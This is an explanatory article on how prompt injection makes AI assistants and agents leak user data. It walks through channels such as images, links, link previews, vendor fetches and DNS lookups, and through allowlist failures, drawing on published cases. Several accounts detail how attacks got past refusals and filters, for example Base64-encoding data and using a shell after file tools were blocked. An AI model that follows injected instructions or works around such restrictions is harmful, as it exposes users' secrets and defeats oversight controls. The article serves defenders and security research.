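If each independent injection attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% at the 69th attempt. If p falls to 0.1%, the chance over a hundred attempts is only about 10%, but over a thousand it is again 63%. Cutting the success rate by a factor of ten therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which is not much of a deterrent when an attempt consists of sending an email.

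Real attempts are not independent, however, and the published success rates are lower than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.6, with p = 17.8%, the formula predicts an 86% chance of at least one success after ten attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200. For Fable 5.1 in the browser, a success rate of 2.64% per attempt, with ten attempts per scenario, should have produced a success in about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but only 10 had one. In the first coding test with probes, a rate of 2.05% per attempt should have produced a success in 39 of the 40 scenarios, but attacks succeeded in 18.

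The main reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. An average attack success rate of 1% might come from a 2% rate in half the scenarios and zero in the other half. After a hundred attempts, an attacker would have succeeded in 87% of the first half and none of the second, or 43% overall, while the formula applied to the 1% average gives 63%. More attempts could never raise the overall figure above 50%. Whenever the rate varies between scenarios, applying the formula to the average overstates the chance of eventual success, though the estimate is closer when rates are low and attempts are few. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.4% at one attempt to 3.6% at ten, where the formula gives 3.9%.

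Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt, which is how the search attacks of Nasr and colleagues reached such high success rates. A defender can learn too, and may block a sender after the first few suspicious emails.

An attacker who doesn't care which recipients fall victim can send the same hidden instruction to a thousand inboxes at once, as Anthropic observes. These attempts are strongly correlated because the same text reaches the same model, so either a great many succeed or almost none do. The correlation doesn't change the expected number of victims, which is the number of recipients times p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. For a thousand recipients and a p of 1%, the expected number is ten.

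### What the refusals are worth

The strongest evidence for model-level defences comes from companies that can observe attacks on their own products. OpenAI knows of attempts to steal data from ChatGPT conversations, and most of them fail because safety training makes the model refuse, so no external control has to act. A defence that stops most attacks without burdening the user is valuable, and it also helps against sabotage and fraud, whereas closing the outbound channel does not.

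The remark about lies is consistent with this. The attacks that fail presumably include many clumsy ones, in which the text openly tells the model to hand over a secret, and a model can refuse those. Other attacks make requests that would be reasonable if the story around them were true, and these are as much a problem for the model as for the detector. The model may have more context, because it has the user's request, but it still cannot check whether a compliance system mentioned in an email exists. OpenAI's count also covers only the cases the company is aware of, so it excludes successful thefts that nobody noticed.

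OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human agent, but adds that relying on such a model is not always feasible or cost-effective. That may be right, but people regularly fall for fraudulent emails, so a model could do better than they do and still be fooled at a rate well above zero.

If a firm receives a thousand injected emails in a year and wants at most a 1% chance that any of them works, the formula requires a success rate p of about one in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that a model's rate is that low, a tester would need roughly 300,000 attempts without a success, again assuming independence. Fable 5.1 had no successful injections in 2,826 requests, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1%, a hundred times the required rate. The calculation also holds only for the attacks in the test, and the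 next attacker may use a different one, as the coding results between February and September show.

Because an agent may not always refuse injected instructions, OpenAI also checks the agent's outgoing requests. The check is meant for cases in which the agent, in the company's words, "is convinced" to follow the instructions.

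## The ways out: images, links, fetches, tools and name lookups

OpenAI's check can stop only the requests that pass through it. In many published leaks, the agent just writes an answer, and the user's browser or a messaging service sends the request to the attacker while displaying it. P(C | F) therefore depends partly on software that the agent's developer may not think of as part of the agent.

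A path of this kind is a *display channel*, in which the model only writes text and the data leaves when another program shows that text. In an *action channel*, the data leaves through a tool call, such as opening a page or posting a comment. The table sorts the channels by what sends the request, because a control must be placed at the sender or along the request's route.

| Channel | Who sends the request | Must the user act to release the data? | Who could notice | Published case |
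|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | User's browser | No | User, if a broken picture shows; employer's network monitoring | ChatGPT and Bing Chat, 2023 |
| Link in an answer | User's browser | Yes, by clicking | User, by reading the address first; employer's network monitoring | Slack AI, 2024 |
| Link preview | Messaging service | No | User, who sees the link; the messaging service | OpenClaw on Telegram, 2026 |
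| Remote image in mail to the user | User's mail program | Yes, by opening the message | User; employer's network monitoring | Copilot Cowork, 2026 |
| Page opened in a browser | Browser that the agent controls | No | User, if watching; employer's network monitoring | Fellou, 2025 |
| Text written to a shared place | Agent's tool, to a service it normally uses | No | Anyone who reads that place | GitHub's MCP server, 2025 |
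| Page fetched by the vendor | Vendor's server | No | Vendor | ShadowLeak, 2025; Atlassian Rovo, 2026 |
| Domain-name lookup | Name resolver, on behalf of the browser or agent | No | Whoever runs the resolver and reads its logs | SalesBleed, 2026 |

Few of the people listed in the fourth column are likely to notice much. An employer's network monitor can show that a laptop contacted an unfamiliar host, but HTTPS hides the path and query string, where the secret usually is, unless the employer decrypts its staff's traffic.

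On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three zero-click attack chains that use prompt injection in emails to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software.

### Images in the answer

*New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Samoilenko, April 2023) describes how a website could obtain a visitor's ChatGPT conversation. When the visitor copies text from the site, a script on the page adds instructions to the copy. When the visitor pastes it into ChatGPT, the model ends its answer with a transparent one-pixel image whose address carries data from the chat in its query string. Samoilenko could also make ChatGPT add such an image to every later answer, so that the attacker's server received each of the visitor's new questions.

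The same instructions sometimes failed because ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run. The model readily appended earlier questions or code, but it was very difficult to make it append passwords or API keys (codes that give a program access to an account). If ChatGPT was responding slowly, the user might also notice something odd as the answer appeared. Samoilenko wrote that the attack used a combination of tricks and exploited no vulnerability, and thought that OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from replying with Markdown images.

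Rehberger reported the same channel to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. OpenAI triaged the report as "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. Microsoft had received Rehberger's report on Bing Chat a day earlier and fixed the problem. In the Bing Chat demonstration, the hostile text was on the web page open beside the chat. An attacker could have planted it there through a comment or an advertisement. The image appeared only after two more exchanges, and its address contained a short summary of the page and the conversation, including a secret from further down the page.

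Microsoft's fix relied at least partly on a *Content Security Policy* (CSP), a header that lists the hosts from which the browser may load a website's images and other resources. Embrace The Red lists four permitted hosts, all belonging to Bing. The browser enforces the policy, so it does not contact the attacker's server, whatever the model writes. Attackers have since found ways to leak data through hosts that such policies permit.

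Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a different method, which OpenAI adopted in December 2023. Before loading an image, the ChatGPT web page sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which classified it as safe or unsafe. OpenAI did not publish the criteria, and enough addresses on Rehberger's server passed the check to spell out short words one letter at a time. The check also had to be built into each app separately. The iPhone app did not have it yet, so the original attack still worked there.

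OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and published a paper on it early in 2026. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger calls the change a significant improvement but warns that a good check helps only where developers remember to use it.

In May 2026 ChatGPT's page was still loading some outside images. Permiso Security found that the page automatically fetched images whose addresses came from a website the assistant had just summarised (The Hacker News, 2026). An address copied unchanged from a website contains nothing from the user's conversation, so the attacker learns little more from the fetch alone than that someone asked for a summary. The greater danger in Permiso's report is phishing, because links from the website appeared as clickable links inside ChatGPT's interface.

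Google's Gemini uses a sanitizer, a program that detects external images in an answer and does not display them. This closes the image channel but also blocks some useful pictures. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* contrasts this with Microsoft's Copilot Chat, where the security company extracted an API key from a developer's environment through an image request. The request went out even though the user saw no picture.

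Checkmarx reported the leak in October 2025. Microsoft replied three weeks later that the behaviour "does not meet our classification for a security vulnerability", because the attack needed several non-default actions by the user, it did not reproduce reliably, and the product displayed warnings. Microsoft also assumes that users review and trust the code they choose to run. The point about reliability may be fair for this demonstration, but the assumption about trust fits less well, because the hostile text can come from an online article that the agent consults rather than from code the user chose to run. Microsoft had also considered the same mechanism in Bing Chat worth fixing two years earlier.

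Google has not been consistent either. In November 2025, a researcher quoted in Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* reported that Antigravity, Google's coding tool, leaked data through Markdown images. Google marked the report as "intended behavior", although its own sanitizer blocks this leak in Gemini.

### Links that need a click

A product that displays no outside images can still leak data through links. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor found such a leak in Slack AI, which answers questions by searching the messages and files a user of the workplace chat service can read. Willison (2024) describes the attack in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*. A user has an API key in a private channel that the attacker cannot open, and the attacker posts instructions in a public channel. When the user asks Slack AI about the key, the search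 brings both the private message and the attacker's post into the same context. The answer then contains a Markdown link, and clicking it sends the key to the attacker's server in the query string.

In Markdown, a link's visible text can differ from its address, so the user may see only an invitation to click. A careful user could check the address first, but few people do that with a link from their own company's assistant.

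Checkmarx reported the equivalent leak in Gemini on 5 October 2025. Google closed the report four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and added that the issue was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Gemini removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service has flagged as malicious, but this does little against data theft because an attacker can register a new domain.

"Infeasible" is too strong as a general claim, because some products can restrict links. In September 2025 Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, introduced Trusted URLs, a control that stops its agent from producing links to domains outside an approved list. A sales assistant can do its job with a short list of sites, but people use Gemini to find pages anywhere on the web. For a product like Gemini, the practical options are to show the user the full address before opening it, or to apply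 different rules to addresses the model composed and addresses it found.

### Link previews

Many messaging services fetch each link in a message to show its title and a thumbnail, which developers call *unfurling*. If a link has a secret in its address, the preview request delivers the secret immediately, without anyone clicking. Rehberger warned of this in August 2024, with Slack and Discord as examples (Willison, 2024, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*). A program that posts to Slack can prevent unfurling by setting the message options `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false.

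The problem grew when people began to run agents through messaging apps. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* examines OpenClaw, a popular agent that users can instruct over Telegram. With the default Telegram settings, an injection in something OpenClaw read could make it reply with a link to the attacker's site that contained the user's data in the query string. Telegram then requested the page to build a preview, which sent the data to the attacker. PromptArmor's demonstration log shows a name and an API key arriving this way. Users can turn previews off by setting `linkPreview: false` in OpenClaw's configuration file. With previews off, PromptArmor's test site received no data.

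A firewall around the machine that runs OpenClaw would detect only a message to Telegram, which the user set OpenClaw up to send. Telegram's preview service receives the full address but has no way to identify part of it as a secret. PromptArmor therefore recommends that messaging services let developers control previews, ideally for individual chats, and that agent developers use that control or pass the choice to the user.

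### Mail to the user's own inbox

Vendors often make an agent ask for approval before it sends an email. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, did not require approval for messages to the user's own inbox. This looks safe because the only recipient is already allowed to see the data.

In May 2026 PromptArmor found that those messages could contain external images. An injected instruction could make Copilot Cowork send the user an email with an image whose address held private data. When the user opened the message, the mail program requested the image from the attacker's server. This is the same image leak, except that the mail program displays the agent's text hours later in a different window.

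A URL holds only a few thousand characters, but that is enough to leak a link to a much larger file. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create pre-authenticated links, which let anyone who has the link download the file without signing in. Willison points out that an attacker who obtains such a link can fetch the whole file.

A mail program that does not load remote images in messages from an agent would close this route. Requiring the user to approve every message would help less, because the email would be addressed to the user, who would have to notice an invisible image in it.

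### Pages that an agent opens on the user's machine

In an action channel, the agent sends the request itself. The simplest case is a browser with a built-in agent. In October 2025, the browser company Brave published an attack on Fellou, one such browser. The user only had to ask Fellou to go to a web page. The page contained instructions for the agent to open the user's Gmail account, read the title of the latest email, and then open an address on the attacker's site with that title in the query string.

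Fellou did not need a password because the user had already signed in to Gmail in the same browser. A user watching the screen could have seen Gmail open and then an unfamiliar site, and Fellou displayed its plan in a sidebar, but someone who delegates a task to an agent may well look away while it runs. Willison could not tell from Brave's report whether Fellou had fixed the flaw. OpenAI applies its check on outgoing data to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser.

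Coding tools have the same weakness and often hold more valuable secrets. In November 2025, PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page with a software integration guide. When the coding tool Antigravity read the page, it collected cloud-service credentials and code from the user's project and sent them to an outside site through its browser. By default, Antigravity's file-reading tools could not open the file that held the credentials. After two of them failed, the model printed the file with a shell command, which the restriction did not cover. The browser had a default list of permitted sites, but the list included one that anyone can use to record incoming requests.

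Ordinary use would probably not have revealed the route through the shell, so P(C | F) has to be judged under attack. Google's page for security researchers lists data theft through the browser agent as a known issue, so Google pays no reward for reporting it. Google said it was working on a fix.

Cursor, another coding tool, gave a similar reply in August 2025. Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, had sent a support email that a company's help-desk software turned into a ticket. When a developer asked Cursor to look at the ticket, the agent, at least some of the time, searched the code for an access token and sent it out in a web address. The ticket did not use the word "token", because models often refuse explicit requests to steal credentials. Cursor called this "a known issue" and advised users to connect only tools that read trusted content. A help desk can hardly follow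 that advice, because its purpose is to receive mail from strangers.

### Writing where the attacker can read

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on GitHub's MCP server, which can read private repositories and write to public ones. The attacker files an issue containing instructions on someone's public repository, and the owner later asks an agent to go through the open issues. The agent follows the instructions, reads the owner's private repositories, and puts what it finds into a pull request on the public repository.

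Every request in this chain goes to GitHub, which the agent has to contact to do its work, so a rule restricting which hosts it can reach would not have blocked these requests. The owner can see the pull request and delete it, but by then the private material has been public for some time.

The most direct remedy is to limit what an agent can do at one time. If the owner gives the agent access to only one repository per session, the agent lacks either the private data or a public place to write it. The software could also block the agent from writing in public once it has read something private, but it must then track what the agent has read.

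### Requests from the vendor's own servers

Priya's firm could install a filter on her laptop to inspect everything her browser sends, but the filter would miss any requests the assistant makes when it fetches web pages from its vendor's data centre.

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes such a leak from ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. A user could connect it to Gmail as well as the web. Radware sent the restructuring email described earlier, with instructions that could be hidden in its formatting. The agent put the employee's details into a web address and opened it. The request came from OpenAI's cloud, and nothing appeared on the user's screen.

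OpenAI credits outside researchers without naming them, but the text it printed matches the email in Radware's appendix, and the user's request matches Radware's almost word for word.

OpenAI reports a 50% success rate and Radware reports 100% in repeated tests, but neither gives the number of attempts. The companies may have tested different emails, because Radware sent OpenAI an improved version a day after its first report and describes the published email as one of several that worked. Radware also found that OpenAI's restrictions did not respond the same way every time. If both companies counted only the runs in which data arrived, the rates measure completed leaks, and the agent followed the instructions at least that often.

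Radware's account of its failures is as useful to a defender as the final result:

1. A plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address failed because the model recognised it as malicious. A version that posed as the user's own wish also failed.
2. The agent treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched for it on the web instead of opening it. The researchers then found out, by asking, which tool opened pages directly.
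3. Instructions to use that tool worked sometimes, and instructions to retry worked more often. In some runs the agent opened the address but left out the personal data.
4. The attack became reliable when the email told the agent to encode the data first, supposedly for security. The encoding, called Base64, turns text into a string of letters and digits that anyone can turn back.

According to Radware, the model encoded the data before the request reached the software that carries it out, so that software received only a harmless-looking string. If so, a filter that checks outgoing requests for names and addresses would have missed the leak.

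OpenAI had been checking image addresses since December 2023, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research, part of the same product, could open. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August, about when Rehberger saw the stronger check on image addresses, and acknowledged it on 3 September. OpenAI's check now covers Deep Research's searches and page visits. A vendor can close a leak on its own side for every user at once, without app updates.

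The disadvantage is that users can do little until the vendor acts. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates an attack on Rovo, an agent that works across Jira, Atlassian's task tracker, and Confluence, its document-sharing product. A user uploads a guide found online with hidden instructions in it and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo adds the contents of tickets and documents to an address on the attacker's site, then opens that address without asking for approval. If the user returns to the chat later, it shows the suggested ticket changes but no sign of the request.

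Rovo's page-opening tool accepted any address, including one the agent had just composed. An organisation could switch off web search for Rovo, but the attack still worked because the setting removed the search tool and left the page-opening tool in place. Rovo also displays Markdown images, which would still let data out if Atlassian fixed the page-opening tool.

PromptArmor reported the Rovo vulnerability to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number, but answered none of its follow-up messages over more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published.

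An attack that starts with a click can also use a vendor's server to send the request. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* covers SearchLeak, which Varonis Threat Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search. The victim only had to click a link, and checking where it led would not have helped because the address was genuinely Microsoft's. The click set off a chain of three flaws, including a server-side request forgery in Bing that made a Microsoft server send a request on the attacker's behalf.

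### Name lookups

Before a computer can send a web request, it has to find the numerical network address of the host. It does this through the Domain Name System (DNS), and the lookup can itself carry data. Suppose an attacker owns `weather.example`. The owner of a domain can create any number of names beneath it, such as `leeds.weather.example`, and chooses the name server that answers questions about them. The leak then takes four steps:

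1. An injected instruction makes the model write an address whose host name begins with an encoded secret and ends in `weather.example`.
2. The browser or agent asks its resolver, a server usually run by the employer or the internet provider, for the numerical address of that name.
3. The resolver has never seen the name, so it has no stored answer. It passes the question to the attacker's name server.
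4. The name server logs the question, which contains the secret. It does not matter what it answers.

All this happens before any web request, so it works even if a firewall blocks web traffic from the machine. The machine contacts only its own resolver, which then contacts the attacker on its behalf. Most firewalls allow traffic to the resolver because almost nothing works without it.

A DNS lookup carries little data, but enough for a leak. A full name may have at most 253 characters, and each part between dots at most 63. DNS ignores capitalization, so a simple encoding uses 32 symbols, or five bits per character. The domain `weather.example` takes 15 characters, and the dots after the four encoded parts take another four. That leaves 234 characters, or 146 bytes, for data. A password fits in one lookup, and a page of 3,000 characters needs 21.

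To close this channel, an operator has to restrict name lookups as well as web requests, for example with a resolver that answers only for approved names. Any check on the addresses the agent requests must also finish before anything looks up the host.

SalesBleed, which Zenity Labs published on 24 September 2026, used lookups against Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents. The attacker submitted an enquiry containing instructions through Web-to-Lead, a standard feature that turns enquiries on a company's public website into customer records. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the new record, the agent followed the instructions and collected company names, deal sizes and other data from the customer database. The record stayed in the database, so each new question about it could trigger the injection again.

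The Trusted URLs control should have blocked the leak, but it mishandled certain domain endings and character sequences, so an address on the attacker's domain could pass, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*. Agentforce put the data into the address of an image, and the employee's browser tried to load the image. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes the technique as DNS-based, while Antipov describes a request to the attacker's server. The accounts are consistent if the data was in the host name, because the browser has to look up that name before requesting the image.

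Agentforce's safeguard ran too late, so the employee could see a message that security policy had blocked the content when the data had already leaked. Antipov compares this with a flaw found the same month in the coding tool Kiro, where data could reach an attacker before the user pressed the button to allow it.

Zenity also got data out through Slack, which requested the attacker's address to build a link preview. Rehberger had warned about this two years earlier. A third flaw let Agentforce post replies in Slack threads without the user's confirmation or a clear indication of who had initiated them. An outsider could use it to send phishing messages under the name of the company's agent.

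Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs filter on 18 August, according to Poireault. By 21 September Zenity had confirmed the remaining fixes, which show who initiated a Slack message and, by default, require the user to confirm before the agent posts. The flaws have no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, found no public evidence that criminals had used them.

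## Lists of permitted destinations and how they leak

Salesforce's Trusted URLs control is an *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations with everything else blocked. SalesBleed got past it because the software misread certain addresses, a bug Salesforce could fix. Data has leaked through several other allowlists even though the software read every address correctly and applied the list as written.

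A list has the advantage of working the same way however the attacker words the injection. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* argues that a company can enumerate the few hosts from which its assistant needs to load pictures, while nobody can enumerate the ways to phrase an injection. In the formula, a list lowers P(C | F) by an amount that depends on which requests it covers and on what each permitted host does with the data it receives.

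### Three places to enforce a list

In the browser, the list takes the form of a CSP, which the website sends along with the page. A short one might read:

`Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src 'self' https://images.example`

Here `'self'` means the website's own address. The `default-src` rule permits resources only from that address. For images, `img-src` replaces that rule and also permits one outside host. If the model's answer contains an image on any other host, the browser does not request it.

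A company that isn't sure which hosts its page needs can first send the policy in the `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only` header. The browser then reports each violation without blocking it, so the company can build the list from real traffic. A CSP governs only what the browser loads into the page. It doesn't stop a user from clicking a link to another site or affect requests from the vendor's own servers.

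The software that carries out tool calls can apply its own list. The `allowed_domains` setting in Anthropic's web-fetching tool for developers confines the tool to named sites. Willison considers this much stronger than the tool's other protections, provided nobody can use the listed sites to extract data, which is hard to guarantee. According to Google's *Allowlist / Denylist*, Antigravity's browser first checks each host against a list of dangerous sites on Google's servers, then checks a text file of permitted addresses on the user's machine. If the address is not in the file, the user sees an "always allow" button, and clicking it adds the address permanently.

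A tool's list of permitted destinations applies only to the requests that the tool checks. According to its documentation, Mantis, a program for running browser agents, checks the address an agent explicitly asks to open, but not redirects to other hosts or the images and frames that a permitted page loads. OpenClaw also intercepts page loads that follow a click or a keystroke, then tries to check the final address again. Neither tool's checks apply if the agent uses a shell to send the request with a different program.

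A network boundary covers every program the agent runs. The operator runs the agent's code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine. All traffic from the sandbox is forced through a proxy, which relays requests and can refuse them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox in which it can read files, write only inside the user's project, and use the network only if the user grants access.

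Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read a credentials file and send its contents to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that detects instructions from third parties could not have caught this, because the user had supplied the text. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the network and the file system work in this situation.

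A sandbox has gaps too. The user's browser usually runs outside it, so an image in the agent's answer can still leak data. Data can also leak through DNS lookups unless the operator restricts them separately. Unless the proxy decrypts HTTPS traffic, its list of permitted destinations can specify hosts but not paths, because the paths are encrypted. Isolation also makes the agent harder to monitor. Companies that tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, found that their security software could not inspect its virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

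### Switching outside access off

The strictest list permits no destinations at all, and OpenAI came close to this in February 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT. OpenAI first offered it to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June. Web browsing in this mode uses only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), no live request then leaves the company's network. ChatGPT may still read an attacker's page among the stored copies and follow the instructions on it, but the attacker's server receives no request.

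Lockdown Mode switches off Deep Research and agent mode. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and it cannot download files for analysis or let code it writes in its Canvas editor use the network. Users can still upload files and generate images. The drawbacks are considerable, since search results may be out of date or missing, and OpenAI says most users don't need the mode.

Lockdown Mode still leaves some channels open. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, states that the setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or automatically disable connected apps in company-managed workspaces. Administrators of those workspaces have to choose which apps and actions to permit, and OpenAI advises against permitting any action that writes data unless they can confirm that an attacker cannot see the result. A user can also turn the mode off for a single chat,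 which restores the usual channels in that chat.

### Permitted hosts that store what anyone sends

Most products need some outside hosts, and a company naturally starts with reputable ones. Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, permitted images from docs.google.com in its CSP. That host also serves Google Forms, which lets anyone create a questionnaire and collect the answers. A form's owner can put an answer into a web address, and Google records it when someone requests that address.

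PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a leak through a permitted host. A user asked the assistant to summarise the last hour's mail, which included an unopened message from an attacker. That message contained an injected request for a feedback form about the search results. The assistant wrote a Markdown image whose URL submitted the contents of the user's emails to the attacker's form. The browser requested the image immediately because the CSP permitted the host. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several sensitive emails in one answer, and parts of more than 40 emails in another test.

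Limiting an agent to GET, the HTTP method browsers use to fetch pages and images, would not have helped. GET requests are supposed to leave the server's data unchanged, but Google Forms accepts submissions through them. Codex lets developers choose which HTTP methods its agent may use, so a developer who permits only GET may expect more protection than this provides.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features on Monday and released a first patch on Tuesday. By 11 January 2026, the day before publication, Superhuman had patched further findings. PromptArmor does not say whether Superhuman removed docs.google.com from the list. Removing it would not have been enough to prevent leaks, because the assistant's web search could open any address. A related product, Superhuman Go, loaded images directly from the attacker's domain.

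In April 2026 PromptArmor used the same Google Forms trick against another vendor's product, OpenAI's Codex, which had recently gained features for everyday work such as sorting email. OpenAI fixed the flaw before PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* appeared in May. Google had made a similar mistake in 2023 with its chatbot Bard. Willison noted in *Hacking Google Bard* that the chatbot's CSP permitted every host under google.com, including one where anyone can run a small program that records incoming requests. Google said it had fixed the problem.

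PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reports that the user's cloud credentials went to webhook.site, which was on Antigravity's default list of permitted destinations. Developers use the site to create a temporary address and inspect whatever arrives there.

Google responded by warning users, when they first open Antigravity, that data may leak. PromptArmor finds it extremely implausible that users will then check every action. Antigravity encourages them to run several agents in the background, and its recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for a review. A later guide by Agentpedia reports that webhook.site was still on the default list, and that Google had classified another leak through it as intended behaviour.

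Deleting one line from the default file would have closed this route, but not all the others. PromptArmor found three more leaks in Antigravity that did not need the browser. In June 2026, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) described another, which relied on images that Antigravity displays in its chat window, where the built-in browser's list does not apply.

### Permitted hosts that serve many accounts

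Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only a short list of hosts. One of them is api.anthropic.com, which the product needs to reach Claude. But the same host serves every Anthropic customer, and the API key in each request determines which account it belongs to. An attacker can open an account, put its key in the injected instructions, and have the agent upload files to that account.

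Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a leak of this kind that Rehberger found in October 2025 in Claude's tool for running code. The default network setting was called "Package managers only", which suggests that the tool could do little more than install software, but the first entry on the list was Anthropic's own API. An attacker could use the API's file-upload function to take up to 30 megabytes at a time, far more than a web address can carry. Claude often refused instructions that contained a visible API key, until Rehberger surrounded them with harmless code.

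Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Five days later it said this had been an error and such leaks were in scope. As a fix, Rehberger had proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

The flaw was still unfixed in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack on a folder of confidential property documents. The user had added a Word file that supposedly contained instructions for analysing such documents, but the file also contained an injection hidden in tiny white type. Cowork uploaded the largest file to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5 to leak data in a different scenario.

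Anthropic has since placed another proxy inside the virtual machine. It decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so a request with the attacker's key fails. It also prevents requests from making Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address. The check has to sit inside the machine because requests from Cowork look like any other customer's when they reach the API. Rehberger had proposed a similar design.

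Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but the incident led it to treat each entry as a grant of capabilities, because the agent can use every function the permitted host offers. It also notes that the standard isolation software held up well and that the proxy it had written itself failed.

Package registries raise the same problem. A coding agent needs to download packages from npm, the main collection of JavaScript software, but anyone with a free account can publish packages there. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns that an injection could make the agent publish private data as a package or upload it to a public GitHub repository. Cloud storage providers often give each customer a separate name under a shared domain, so an entry such as `*.amazonaws.com`, where the asterisk stands for any name, allows traffic to the attacker's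 storage as well as the user's.

### A listed domain that has expired

ForcedLeak, a flaw that the security company Noma reported in July 2025, led Salesforce to introduce Trusted URLs. As in SalesBleed a year later, the attacker submitted instructions through Web-to-Lead, and the agent followed them when an employee asked about the new record. The agent collected email addresses from the customer database and put them into an image URL.

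Salesforce's CSP, which should have blocked the image, still permitted my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had lapsed. The researchers bought the domain for $5, according to BeyondMachines, and the browser then sent the data to their server. The news site Salesforce Ben quotes Noma as saying that the leak would have been impossible without this step.

The entry became dangerous when Salesforce let the domain's registration lapse. The list had not changed, so reviewing the header when someone edits it would not have caught the problem. Salesforce re-registered the domain and corrected the CSP. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs on 8 September, and the flaw became public on 25 September.

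### Permitted hosts that pass the request on

A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which points the client to another address. Some websites have an *open redirect*, an address that accepts any destination as a parameter and forwards visitors there. A tool that checks only the first address, as Mantis does, would follow an open redirect on a permitted site to the attacker. OpenAI gives this as one reason a list of trusted sites is not a complete solution.

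Browsers are less exposed because they check the host against the CSP again after a redirect. But they ignore the path in that check, so if a policy permits only one folder on a host, a redirect from another permitted address can still reach the rest of that host.

A server that fetches pages on request is more dangerous, because the browser never contacts the attacker at all. EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, relied on such a server. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out the steps:

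1. An outsider sends an employee an email with instructions worded as if for a human reader, so Microsoft's injection classifier does not flag them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and the software retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot writes an image address containing data from those documents. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary Markdown links and images, but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line.
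4. The CSP would have blocked the attacker's host, so the image address points to a preview service of Microsoft Teams, which the CSP permits. The attacker's address is a parameter inside it.
5. The browser contacts Teams, and the Teams service fetches the attacker's address, which contains the secret.

Willison (2025) described the Teams address as an open redirect. The fix depends on whether the address redirected the browser or Microsoft's server fetched the content. The browser would have checked an ordinary redirect against the CSP again and blocked an unlisted host, but no CSP can block a fetch by Microsoft's server. The trackr.live account also describes a server-side fetch, and mentions an alternative route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, which required the victim to accept an invitation.

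Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. This makes the chain harder to build but does not change what a permitted host may do with an address it receives.

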